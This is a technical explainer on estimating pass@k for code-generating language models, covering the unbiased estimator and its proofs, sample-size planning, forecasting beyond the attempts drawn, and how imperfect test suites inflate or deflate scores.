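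With n attempts, the probability of any particular sequence of passes and failures is a product of n factors, each p or 1 − p. The average of any estimate is a weighted sum of these products, so it is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. The target, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is a polynomial of degree k. Two polynomials that agree at every p between 0 and 1 must be identical, so no estimate can be unbiased if k is greater than n. Walder and Karkhanis derive this limit from a general theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1950. The same limit appears in *How many faces can be recognized?* (2016), which uses tests on a limited number of faces to predict how accurately a system would identify a person among many more.

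The plug-in formula still gives an estimate when k is greater than n, but with a single attempt that estimate is always 0 or 1 and averages p. At p = 0.17, the average estimate of pass@10 is therefore 17%, while the true value is 84.5%. Estimating pass@k for k greater than n requires an assumption about how p varies across problems. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, recommend using the counting formula when n is at least k and fitting a model of that variation otherwise.

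### Why no unbiased estimator is less noisy

For independent attempts, no other unbiased estimator of pass@k has a lower variance, whatever the value of p. The proof has two parts.

The estimator has lower variance than any unbiased rule that also depends on the order of the passes. One such rule is the direct check, which tests whether any of the first k of the n attempts passes. If three of ten attempts pass, every arrangement of the three passes is equally likely, whatever p is, so the order carries no information about p. Averaging the rule over all possible orders keeps its expected value and removes the variance due to order, by the Rao–Blackwell theorem. For the direct check, this average is exactly the counting formula.

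Second, only one unbiased rule depends on c alone. If there were two, the difference between them, d(c), would have to average zero for every p:

Σ d(c) C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n − c) = 0

Dividing by (1 − p)^n and writing r for p/(1 − p) turns the left side into a polynomial in r with coefficients d(c) C(n, c). The polynomial equals zero for every positive r, so every coefficient is zero and the two rules are the same. Averaging any unbiased rule over orders therefore gives the counting formula, and the averaging can't raise the rule's variance. This step is a case of the Lehmann–Scheffé theorem. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (2021), a review of statistical methods for medical trials, includes both theorems. Stopping such trials early causes the same kind of bias as in the example above.

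The result covers only unbiased estimators. A biased one can have a lower variance, as the plug-in estimate does in the two-attempt case.

### Computing it

The binomial coefficients get very large. C(200, 100) is about 9 × 10^58, far more than a 64-bit integer can hold. Most of the factors cancel, however, and the ratio becomes a product with one factor for each pass:

C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) × … × (1 − k/n)

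For n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5, the denominators are 8, 9 and 10, and the product is 3/8 × 4/9 × 5/10 = 0.083, as before. If fewer than k attempts failed, every group of k must contain a pass, so the estimate is 1. In Python:

```python
def pass_at_k(n, c, k):
    if k > n:
        raise ValueError("pass@k needs at least k attempts")
    if n - c < k:
        return 1.0
    all_fail = 1.0
    for i in range(n - c + 1, n + 1):
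        all_fail *= 1 - k / i
    return 1 - all_fail
```

The short function that Chen and colleagues published omits the first check. If all five attempts at a problem fail and k = 10, the function returns 1.0 because there are fewer than ten failures, so a problem that the model never solved counts as a certain success.

OpenAI's *human-eval*, the program for running HumanEval, avoids this by not reporting pass@k when there are fewer than k attempts. Hugging Face's *code eval* also drops a value of k for the whole benchmark if any problem has too few attempts. Anyone who copies the function without the surrounding program loses that protection. Small rounding errors are harmless, as when *human-eval* prints a pass@1 of 0.4999999999999999 instead of 0.5 for OpenAI's example data.

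### Common mistakes

Some evaluators add up the passes for the whole benchmark and apply the formula once, which inflates the score just as putting the average pass@1 into the formula does. Suppose the three Codex problems each get 200 attempts, with 180, 34 and 1 passes. Averaging the three pass@10 estimates gives 63.4%, while pooling the counts into 215 passes out of 600 gives about 99%.

Another mistake is to treat the unit tests in a single attempt as the n attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* illustrates this with two agents that each pass 40% of their tests in one attempt. With 4 of 10 tests passed, the formula gives a pass@5 of 0.976, and with 2 of 5 it gives 1.000. Neither agent passed all its tests, so neither solved the problem, and the second scores higher only because it had fewer tests. For a set of simulated agents, the mistake produced pass@5 scores of 0.96 to 0.98, when the correct scores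 were between 0 and 0.125. The simulations don't measure how often evaluators make this mistake.

Results tables often mix scores from different procedures. *Dr. Boot* (van der Vleuten, 2023) found that most papers after Codex used the new formula, but at least one seemed to use the direct check, and papers also differed in whether they sampled or used greedy decoding. The direct check and the formula have the same average, so using both doesn't bias the comparison, but the direct check is much noisier. On a benchmark of 164 problems with p = 0.17, the standard deviation of a pass@10 score is 2.8 points with the direct check and 0.4 points with the formula and 200 attempts. A three-point lead for a model scored by the direct check could therefore easily be due to chance. Including plug-in scores is worse, because they are too low by an amount that depends on n.

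The word "unbiased" also causes confusion. *Cogito, ergo sum* (2025), a paper about code generation, wrongly describes pass@k as a metric for recommendation systems and the unbiased formula as a correction for "inherent biases in the recommendation process". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the direct check biased, although its problem is high variance, not bias. For an example in which 50 of 200 attempts pass, it gives pass@10 as about 0.94, which is the plug-in value. The unbiased formula gives 0.948.

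An unbiased estimate can be very imprecise. For the hardest of the three Codex problems, with p = 0.005, the true pass@100 is 39.4%. In 200 attempts, there is a 37% chance of no passes, which gives an estimate of 0, and a 37% chance of one pass, which gives 50%. Two passes give 75%. No possible estimate is within ten points of the true value, even though the estimates average to it over many repetitions. Choosing an unbiased formula therefore doesn't settle how many attempts an evaluation needs.

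An unbiased score is not necessarily valid. The formula estimates how often at least one of k attempts passes the tests, so if the tests accept wrong programs, it counts those programs as successes however large n is.

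## How many attempts to draw

Repeating an evaluation gives a slightly different score because the model's attempts differ each time. A different set of problems would also change the score. Drawing more attempts per problem reduces the error from chance in the attempts, but not the error from the choice of problems.

### Attempts and problems

For pass@1, the estimate for a problem is its pass rate c/n, and its variance is p(1 − p)/n. If all N problems in a benchmark have the same p, the standard error of the score (its standard deviation over repeated evaluations) is √(p(1 − p)/(nN)). For 100 problems with p = 0.5, the standard error is 5 percentage points with one attempt per problem and 1.6 points with ten.

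When problems vary in difficulty, the attempts contribute less error, because a problem that the model always or never solves gives the same result on every attempt. The table below is for 100 problems drawn at random from a large pool in which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average p is still 0.5.

| Attempts per problem | Error from the attempts | Error from the choice of problems | Both together |
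| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.1 points | 2.9 points | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 2.9 points | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 0.4 points | 2.9 points | 2.9 points |

Which column matters depends on the claim. For a claim that one model beats another on these 100 problems, only the error from the attempts counts. For a claim about programming problems of this kind in general, both errors count, and beyond about ten attempts per problem, only adding problems reduces the error much further.

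Published error bars usually apply to the broader claim. *LLM Post-Training as Brownfield Maintenance* (2026) drew 16 attempts at each of 65 CodeForces and 175 LiveCodeBench problems and calculated 95% intervals with a bootstrap over problems, which repeatedly resamples the problems with replacement and measures how much the score varies. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) uses standard errors over problems and warns that they show variation across problems, not across repeated attempts at one problem.

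These error bars can make two models look indistinguishable when they aren't. Suppose model B's p is 0.05 higher than model A's on every problem. The choice of problems adds a 2.9-point error to each score but none to the difference between the scores, because both models were tested on the same problems. Calculating the standard error from the problem-by-problem differences avoids this mistake.

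The usual interval of two standard errors either side of the score also assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, which the central limit theorem justifies only when there are enough problems. A model that passes all 50 problems of a small benchmark has an estimated standard error of zero, even though its true score is still uncertain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a hierarchical Bayesian model for pass@k instead. This model treats each problem's p as a draw from a distribution, and estimates that distribution together with the p values.

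### Why large k needs more attempts

The first success among n attempts at a problem raises its estimated pass@k from 0 to k/n. With 200 attempts, one lucky success therefore adds 0.5 to a hard problem's estimated pass@100 but only 0.005 to its estimated pass@1.

The estimate gets noisier quickly as k grows. For a problem with p = 0.01 and 100 attempts, its standard deviation is 1 point at k = 1 and 48 points at k = 100, where the counting formula only checks whether any of the 100 attempts passed. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports pass@256 from 256 attempts per problem, so each problem scores either 0 or 1 at k = 256.

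*QuestA* (2025) sets n to at least 2k to reduce the variance. This helps only modestly, because at n = 2k a single passing sample still raises a problem's estimated pass@k from 0 to 0.5.

Chen and colleagues could draw 200 attempts per problem because each one was a short function. Later studies often draw 20, as Nichols and colleagues did for parallel code. Yadav, Beniwal and Singh (2024), in *PythonSaga*, also drew 20 attempts per problem for every model on their 185 Python problems. They note that the evaluation of StarCoder, an open code model, used 200 attempts for openly available models and 20 for models reached through a paid interface.

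Twenty attempts per problem give an unreliable estimate of pass@k when a model rarely succeeds. On PythonSaga, StarCoderBase scored 0.29% at pass@1 (about 11 passes in 3,700 attempts) and its successor StarCoder2 scored 0.24% (about 9). At pass@10, StarCoder2 scored higher, with 2.17% against 1.49%. A single pass on an otherwise unsolved problem adds 0.27 points to pass@10, so two or three lucky attempts would account for the gap.

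Repair studies draw even fewer samples. In *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models*, Campos, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on bugs in Java, JavaScript, Python and PHP. They drew 15 patches per bug, about 195,000 in all, and compared the models with a Wilcoxon test, which uses ranks and so doesn't assume a normal distribution.

### One run per task on real repositories

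On repository-level benchmarks, n is often 1. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens on their 60,000 attempts to fix SWE-bench Verified bugs, or about 426,000 tokens per attempt. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, one attempt would cost about $1.30, one run through all 500 bugs about $640, and ten runs about $6,400.

One study ran twelve configurations ten times each. Within a configuration, the lowest and highest pass@1 differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At that median, two runs of the same agent would differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time.

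These deviations are smaller than they would be if every bug were equally hard. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, but the standard deviation would be 2.1 points if every bug had a p of 0.344. There are many bugs that the model always fixes or never fixes, and these add no variation to the score.

One of their examples shows how a small difference between runs can change the result. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 wrote identical text for the first 93 tokens of reasoning about a Django bug. Then one wrote "Let me search" and the other wrote "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its new method in the wrong place, which broke the syntax. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and fixed the bug.

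Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the 5% significance level. At the median deviation, a 2-point gain in pass@1 takes 9 runs to detect and a 1-point gain takes 36. The number for a 1-point gain ranges from 8 runs at the lowest deviation they saw to 51 at the highest. A 10-point gain takes one run to detect.

These figures hold for 500 problems. On 100 problems of the same mix, the standard deviation of a run is about 2.2 times as large, and detecting a 2-point gain takes 45 runs. The total is 4,500 attempts in both cases. For pass@1, spreading attempts over many problems is better than repeating them on a few, because it also reduces the error from the choice of problems.

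Researchers rarely meet this standard. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tests 35 successive releases of a coding agent, running each twice on 50 SWE-bench Verified bugs. If its spread resembles the one above, a difference of less than about 9 points between two releases could easily be due to chance, though a trend across many releases would be more trustworthy. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) instead runs each pairing it compares 52 times on a single task. This measures the variation on that task well but gives no information about other tasks.

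*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that the spread measured on SWE-bench Verified doesn't apply everywhere, so evaluators should measure their own before trusting a gain of 2 or 3 points. It also warns against picking the best run after seeing the results. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs averages 2.3 points above the true score.

According to Conn (2026), in *DeltaSelect*, Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five trials per task for its leaderboard, and DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long tasks (not the model of the same name), uses four. Conn used DeepSWE's published trials to test how informative a single run of a task is. For each task, Conn drew one trial at random for each combination of model and reasoning setting, correlated these results with the scores on the full benchmark, and repeated this 10,000 times. With pass-or-fail scoring, only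 11 tasks had a correlation of at least 0.5 in 95% of the draws. When scored by the share of new tests passed, 22 tasks did.

Conn's remedy is to compare two versions of an agent on a few of the most informative tasks, using partial credit. In a trial on changes to an agent's instructions, the cost of an evaluation fell clearly, from $4.18 to $1.75 (p = 0.008). The score rose from 36.5% to 42.4%, but a gain of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). The method suits a developer who makes frequent changes, but it can't replace the full benchmark.

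### How many hard problems there are

When k is greater than n, an estimate of pass@k depends mainly on how many problems the evaluator assumes have a very small p.

When p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over that range. With q = 1 − p, this average is the area under the curve q^k from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1).

The beta distribution generalises this case. Its density is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1), and α = β = 1 gives the even spread. The smaller α is, the more problems crowd towards p = 0. Averaging (1 − p)^k over the distribution multiplies k fractions together:

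unsolved share = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

For large k, this product falls in proportion to k^(−α). *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derives the same kind of decay by assuming that failure probabilities follow a beta distribution. The table shows this decay for β = 1.

| α | pass@1 | Unsolved at k = 10 | Unsolved at k = 100 | Unsolved at k = 1,000 | Extra attempts to halve the unsolved share |
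| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 2 times as many |
| 0.5 | 33% | 27.0% | 8.8% | 2.8% | 4 times as many |
| 0.2 | 17% | 57.3% | 36.5% | 23.1% | 32 times as many |

### Predicting pass@k beyond the attempts drawn

The simplest way to forecast pass@k is to extend a fitted curve. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, fitted pass@k ≈ exp(a × k^b), where a and b are both negative. Plotting the logarithm of −log(pass@k) against the logarithm of k then gives a straight line, so two fitted numbers are enough to forecast pass@k at any k. The fit was approximate, and worst on a set of formal mathematics problems.

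Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found several problems with fitting straight lines on logarithmic scales. The points on the curve aren't independent, because the estimates at every k come from the same attempts. If a problem has both passing and failing attempts, its estimate at one k fixes its estimates at all the others. Ordinary regression also gives all points equal weight, although those at large k are much noisier. Some datasets don't follow a power law.

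Even when the unsolved share follows a power law, it may do so only at values of k too large for the evaluator to sample. Suppose the unsolved share is 0.8/k + 0.1/k^0.2. It drops from 90% at k = 1 to 14% at k = 10, and a power law fitted to those two points predicts 0.4% at k = 1,000. The true figure is 2.6%, because the second term shrinks more slowly and makes up most of the total by then.

However, the regression in their paper differs slightly from the one in *Large Language Monkeys*. As they write it, they fit a straight line to −log(pass@k) itself against log k, which can predict pass rates above 100%. It often did in their tests, and they capped those predictions at 100%. The original curve can't exceed 100%, so the change in regression may explain some of the straight line's poor results.

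In an earlier alternative, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated p for each problem, sorted the estimates into bins and fitted a scaled beta distribution to the bins. On simulated data, this method estimated the power law's exponent with about a tenth of the error of regression. Kazdan and Schaeffer worked on both papers. The later one found that the binning puts too much weight near p = 0, which makes the forecasts of pass@k too low.

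Their replacement skips estimating each p and instead assumes that the p values come from a beta distribution and that the number of passes on each problem is binomial. This beta-binomial model gives the probability of any set of counts. A computer searches for the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, and the product formula above then gives the forecast. Problems with 0 passes in 10 attempts need no special treatment, nor do benchmarks with different numbers of attempts per problem.

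Kazdan and colleagues use that freedom to make more attempts at the hardest problems. At each step, they take the problems with the fewest passes so far and make the next attempt at the one with the fewest attempts. A problem that the model solves on the first try gets no more attempts until every other problem has been solved once.

A problem with p = 0.25 and one with p = 0.75 will both be solved long before k = 1,000, so there is little point in telling them apart. For a simplified estimator, Kazdan and colleagues proved that the best number of attempts for a problem is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)). That number is largest at p = 1/(2k), or 0.0005 for k = 1,000, and practically zero for easy problems. Nobody knows p in advance, so their rule only approximates this allocation.

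The counting formula is now biased because the number of attempts depends on the results, as it does when an evaluator stops at the first pass. The beta-binomial fit is still valid because the rule depends only on past results. However, the fit requires independent attempts, which excludes agents that see why their last patch failed.

Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on stored results with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, including programming-contest problems from CodeContests and competition problems from the MATH dataset. They fitted each method to a small sample of the attempts and compared its forecasts, for k up to 1,000, with the pass@k calculated from all 10,000 attempts per problem. With a budget of 10,000 attempts in total, or roughly 70 to 80 per problem, their method's forecasts were the most accurate on both sets. For some models, its mean squared error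 was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

The real datasets don't show how much of the gain comes from the allocation rule and how much from the beta-binomial model, but simulations separate the two. In one simulation, 64 problems had evenly spread success probabilities and the budget was 256 attempts. The beta-binomial model's typical error in pass@1000 was 0.4 points with equal allocation and 0.2 points with the rule, while the binned method's was 17 and 5 points. The choice of model therefore mattered far more than the allocation here, although an even spread is itself a beta distribution and so favours the beta-binomial model. When most problems are hard, the rule hardly differs from equal allocation.

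*Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses adaptive allocation to compare models. Its Bayesian method computes an interval for each model's score and draws more attempts until the interval is narrow enough. It declares two models different only if their intervals don't overlap. In simulations and on competition mathematics, its rankings settled with fewer attempts than pass@k needed. Requiring that intervals not overlap is stricter than testing the difference directly, so the method will miss some real differences.

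### When the forecasts fail

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, checked the beta-binomial model on the same 10,000 attempts per problem. They calculated the pass counts that 64 attempts per problem would produce on average, fitted the model to those counts and used it to forecast pass@1000.

| Problems and model | Forecast pass@1000 | Reference pass@1000 |
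| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 91.3% | 93.4% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 95.7% | 97.0% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 27.7% | 31.9% |
| GSM8K (school maths), Llama-3-70B | 99.999% | 99.8% |

The forecasts are within about 4 points, which is good for a forecast that reaches almost 16 times as far as the data. But on GSM8K, the beta model understates the share of problems still unsolved by a factor of about 200. Llama-3-70B passed one of the 127 problems in only 13 of 10,000 attempts and each of the others in more than a fifth of attempts. No smooth beta distribution fits one very hard problem and 126 fairly easy ones. The error of 0.2 points is harmless when comparing code models, but it would be serious when estimating how often a problem stays unsolved after many attempts.

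On CodeContests, 87 of the 140 problems had no passes in 10,000 attempts, which makes pass@1000 hard to estimate. Setting p to 0 for these problems gives a pass@1000 of 28.7%. The reference value in the table allows for a small nonzero p and is 3 points higher. Even 10,000 attempts aren't enough to tell whether p is 0 or only small, since a problem with p = 0.0003 has a 5% chance of having no passes, even though its pass@1000 is 26%.

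A beta distribution gives no weight to problems that a model can't solve, so its forecast always rises towards 100% as k grows. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec et al., ICML 2026) addresses this with "zero inflation", which assumes that a share z of the problems has p = 0 and the rest follow a beta distribution. The forecast then levels off at 1 − z.

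Their method is otherwise close to the beta-binomial fit. It estimates the distribution of p across all the problems and uses it to improve the estimate for each one, which helps when a problem has few attempts. It also calculates how much further sampling is likely to raise the score. Verine and colleagues tested it on CodeContests, MBPP and HumanEval, and found zero inflation particularly informative where many problems had a p close to zero. Its weakness is that 100 failed attempts can't distinguish a problem with p = 0 from one with p = 0.0001. If the method counts the second kind as impossible, its forecast for k = 10,000 will be too low.

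Adding more problems does not make up for having fewer than k attempts at each. With one attempt at each problem, a model that has a 50% chance on every problem looks the same as one that always solves half of them and never solves the rest, but the first has a pass@2 of 75% and the second 50%. Singh and Singh proved that, for problems drawn from a large population, n attempts at each reveal the averages of p, p², up to p^n, where p is the chance that one attempt solves a given problem. Pass@k depends on the averages up to p^k, so when k is greater than n, several values of pass@k are compatible with the same data, except in special cases.

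With 16 attempts per problem, the share of MATH problems that Llama-3-70B leaves unsolved at k = 1,000 could be anywhere between 0.003% and 7.6%, even with unlimited problems. With 64 attempts, the range narrows to between 3.08% and 3.19%. A real benchmark of 128 problems adds ordinary sampling error. Singh and Singh derive a cautious 95% interval from the problems with no passes in 16 attempts, and it typically runs from almost zero to 27.5%.

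### Choosing n

When n is at least k, a simple worst-case formula gives the number of attempts. The counting formula is never noisier than an average of n/k separate direct checks, each of which has a standard deviation of at most 50 points. The standard error of a benchmark's pass@k is therefore at most 50 × √(k/(nN)) points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, the difference has to be about 2.8 times its own standard error. For two models with n attempts at each of N problems, and a true difference of d (written as a fraction, so 5 points is 0.05), this gives:

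n ≥ 4k/(N × d²)

| k | Problems (N) | Difference (d) | Attempts per problem, for each model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500 | 2 points | 20 |
| 1 | 164 | 5 points | 10 |
| 10 | 164 | 5 points | 98 |
| 100 | 164 | 5 points | 976 |

By the same formula, Codex's 200 attempts at each HumanEval problem are enough to detect a difference of 1.1 points at pass@1, 3.5 points at pass@10 and 11 points at pass@100. Real benchmarks usually do better than the worst case, so a small trial run can reduce the cost. The steps are as follows:

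1. Decide on k and on the smallest difference that would change a decision. Take n from the formula, and raise it to k if it is lower.
2. Make a few attempts, say m = 5, at every problem. For pass@1, the average of c(m − c)/(m(m − 1)) over the problems estimates the average of p(1 − p), which the formula takes to be 0.25. Scale n down in proportion. On SWE-bench Verified, the average is about 0.11, which turns 20 runs into the 9 that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend. For larger k, fit a beta-binomial model to the trial run and simulate the evaluation at several values of n.
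3. Fix n before the main evaluation, and draw the attempts afresh.
4. Calculate the difference between the models problem by problem. If the claim is meant to hold beyond the benchmark, use the standard error of those differences across problems. If that is too large, add problems, because a larger n won't help much.
5. If n is unaffordable, lower k or accept a larger d. If a forecast is unavoidable, test it first on data already collected, for example by fitting the model to 16 of 64 attempts and predicting pass@64. Report the result as a forecast, with the model behind it and the range that the data alone allow.

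## Test cases as the judge

Every formula so far starts from a count of passes. To get that count, an evaluator needs a way to mark any program a model might write as pass or fail. Tests can do this because they check only what a program does on chosen inputs, not how it is written.

### Comparing text

Before HumanEval, most evaluations compared the model's program with a reference solution. Some required an exact match, while others used a similarity score such as BLEU, a machine translation metric that measures how many short word sequences the output shares with the reference.

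The trouble is that a problem has many right programs, and the reference is only one of them. This line solves the Codex problem of summing the odd numbers at even positions in a list:

```python
sum(x for i, x in enumerate(lst) if i % 2 == 0 and x % 2 == 1)
```

Changing the 0 to a 1 leaves the text almost identical but makes the program wrongly add up the odd numbers at odd positions. A correct four-line loop would share much less text with the original.

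Chen and colleagues calculated BLEU scores for the HumanEval programs written by the 12-billion-parameter Codex. For four randomly chosen problems, they plotted the scores of correct and incorrect programs and found that the two sets overlapped heavily. Incorrect programs often scored higher, so no cut-off score would have separated them from the correct ones.

Exact matching rarely accepts a wrong program, but it rejects many correct ones. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, cite a study of 177 patches that reviewers had judged correct, 45 of which differed in syntax from the developer's patch. Under exact matching, pass@k would be the probability that at least one of k attempts reproduces the reference, which would reward a model for memorising the reference. Under a similarity cut-off, it would be the probability that at least one attempt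 is similar enough to the reference.

### Judging without running the program

Static analysis tools inspect code without running it and flag problems such as undefined names or unsafe calls. If a clean report counted as a pass, a program that did nothing would usually pass. This is a risk in repair, where a model may leave the code unchanged. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), a study of 212 changes to open-source projects, lists such empty patches among the kinds of incorrect output. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) run two static analysers in *CodeAssay*, a benchmark of 185 Python tasks, but report the findings separately from correctness.

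Another option is to ask a language model whether the program meets its description. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), three models were 52% to 78% accurate on HumanEval with a plain prompt. Newer models do better. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, showed six recent models short programs, some with planted bugs. Asked only for a verdict, the models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 10.6% of those labelled correct. Many of the rejected "correct" programs had real defects that the tests had missed. After Farrag corrected the labels, the models had wrongly rejected 3.7% of the correct programs.

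That 1.0% probably understates how often a judge would accept a model's own mistakes, which tend to look more plausible than planted bugs. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the verdicts of eight model judges on wrong answers to maths problems. A judge picked at random accepted 51% of them, and a third of them convinced at least six of the eight. Taking a majority vote of nine calls raised the acceptance rate to 53%, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. With a judge like this, pass@k would measure the chance that at least one of k attempts is convincing, whether or not it is correct.

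### The two errors of a test suite

Tests make mistakes too. They can accept a wrong program, which is a false pass, or reject a right one.

HumanEval's problem 58 asks for a sorted list of the elements that two lists have in common, without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote a function that sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a Python data type that doesn't keep its contents in order. The original tests used numbers such as 2, 3 and 4, which happen to come out of a set in order, so the function passed. With 1, 6 and 8, the 8 comes out first, so the function's answer is wrong.

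When tests wrongly reject a program, it is often because they check for behavior that the problem description doesn't specify. For example, some programs for HumanEval's problem 149 raise an error when given an empty list, but the stronger tests require them to return an empty list.

The software that runs the tests can also produce wrong results. The code released with Jin and Chen's *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) defined the checks for MBPP problems but never ran them, so 252 buggy programs passed. When Farrag ran the checks while replicating the study, none of these programs passed.

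Siddeeq and colleagues found both errors when a second author audited the first 138 tasks of CodeAssay. For 59 tasks, the auditor wrote a wrong program that passed the tests. For 28, the tests required behaviour that the description did not state. After repairing the tasks, they regraded 1,890 stored programs, and 83 changed from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. The overall score rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%, but the gap between the best and worst models grew from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points, so the faulty tests had hidden about half of it.

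Evaluators easily blame the model when a test wrongly rejects its code. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which describes a benchmark for reviving old software, reports 28 defects in the benchmark's checks. Of these, 24 made a check reject acceptable work and 2 made one accept incorrect work. The benchmark's builders had at first blamed the model in all but one case.

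Tests that reject correct programs at random have little effect on pass@k when k is large. Suppose half of a model's attempts are correct and the tests randomly reject a fifth of those. Pass@1 falls from 50% to 40%, but pass@10 only falls from 99.9% to 99.4%, because extra attempts make up for the rejections. If the tests require something the model never produces, however, pass@k is zero at every k. The chance of a false pass grows with k, because each extra attempt could be an incorrect program that passes the tests.

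### More tests for HumanEval

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, measured how much HumanEval's scores depended on its small test suites. Their system, EvalPlus, prompted ChatGPT with each reference solution and some existing inputs to generate harder ones. EvalPlus then made many variations of these inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. It discarded inputs that broke the problem's conditions, such as a negative number where the function expects a positive one. A model's program passed if its output matched the reference solution's on every remaining input. The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.

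Pass@k for 26 models was lower on the new version, HumanEval+, and the largest drop was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on k. Two 34-billion-parameter open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored above ChatGPT on HumanEval+ but not on HumanEval.

Some of HumanEval's own reference solutions were also wrong. In Farrag's later audit, 17 of the 164 failed the stronger tests.

### Audits of newer tests

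LiveCodeBench has many more tests per problem than HumanEval, but it also accepts wrong programs. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took model-written solutions that had passed its tests and submitted them to LeetCode, the programming site where many of the problems originated. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. If 40% of a model's passes on the hard problems were wrong, a measured pass@1 of 30% would correspond to a true pass@1 of 18%.

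Expert-written suites do better, but they also accept some wrong programs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) checked 20,375 programs that people had submitted to 106 problems on AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site. The official tests had accepted all of them. A coding agent wrote new tests for each problem from its description and one accepted solution, without seeing the official tests or the programs being checked. It exposed 589 wrong programs, or 2.9%. Five agents together exposed 906, or 4.4%. The official tests were still better overall, since they caught 1,136 wrong programs that the single agent's tests missed.

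The number of tests affects current models' scores too. In *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of competition problems, every model, including reasoning models such as o4-mini, scored lower as the evaluators used more test cases.

### What false passes do as k grows

Suppose an attempt is right with probability p, and wrong but accepted with probability f. If the tests accept every right program, an attempt fails with probability 1 − p − f, so:

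measured pass@k = 1 − (1 − p − f)^k

The true score is still 1 − (1 − p)^k. The measured score exceeds it most on problems that the model can't solve. If p = 0 and f = 0.05, the true score is zero at every k, but the measured score is 5% at k = 1, 40% at k = 10 and 92% at k = 50.

The table below is for a benchmark in which half the problems are of this kind. On the other half, p = 0.5 and f = 0.

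| k | Measured pass@k | True pass@k | Share of "solved" problems that are truly solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27.5% | 25.0% | 91% |
| 10 | 70.0% | 50.0% | 71% |
| 50 | 96.2% | 50.0% | 52% |

Between k = 10 and k = 50, the measured score rises by 26 points and the true score by less than 0.1. By k = 10 the model has solved nearly all the problems it can solve, so almost every new pass after that is false, even though the tests are no worse at k = 50 than at k = 1.

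For the same reason, a pass that comes after many failures is more likely to be false than an early one. Suppose the tests accept 5% of wrong programs on every problem. If half of a model's attempts at a problem pass, about 5% of those passes are false. If one in eight attempts passes, about 37% of the passes are false, and if one in twenty passes, all of them are.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, prove a general version of this and test it on maths answers that an automatic checker had accepted. Human experts judged 28% of the accepted answers wrong on problems where the model needed two attempts to get an answer accepted, 35% where it needed three or four, and 49% where it needed five to eight. Two model judges showed the same trend but in most cases found fewer than half as many errors as the experts.

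### Resampling with imperfect tests

An obvious way to use pass@k in practice is to draw attempts until one passes the tests, then use that program. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested how well this works in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (originally titled "Inference Scaling fLaws"). They drew at least 200 attempts per HumanEval problem from each of several models, using the original tests to accept or reject attempts and HumanEval+ to decide which were correct.

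With unlimited attempts, the chance of getting a correct program for a given problem is p/(p + f), the share of passing attempts that are correct. This share was lower for weaker models. For many of them, it was below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would have let them catch up. The effect came mostly from the problems with poor tests.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They scored each right program as 1, subtracted between 0 and 8 for each false pass, and subtracted nothing for making attempts. When the penalty for a false pass was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they show. If the penalty was high enough, the best choice was to make no attempts.

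The result is similar for the two-part benchmark above. If a false pass subtracts 4 from the payoff, the average payoff per problem is 0.15 with one attempt, 0.18 with two, 0.15 with three, and negative with six or more. Each extra attempt is less likely than the last to solve one of the easy problems, but almost as likely to produce a false pass on the others.

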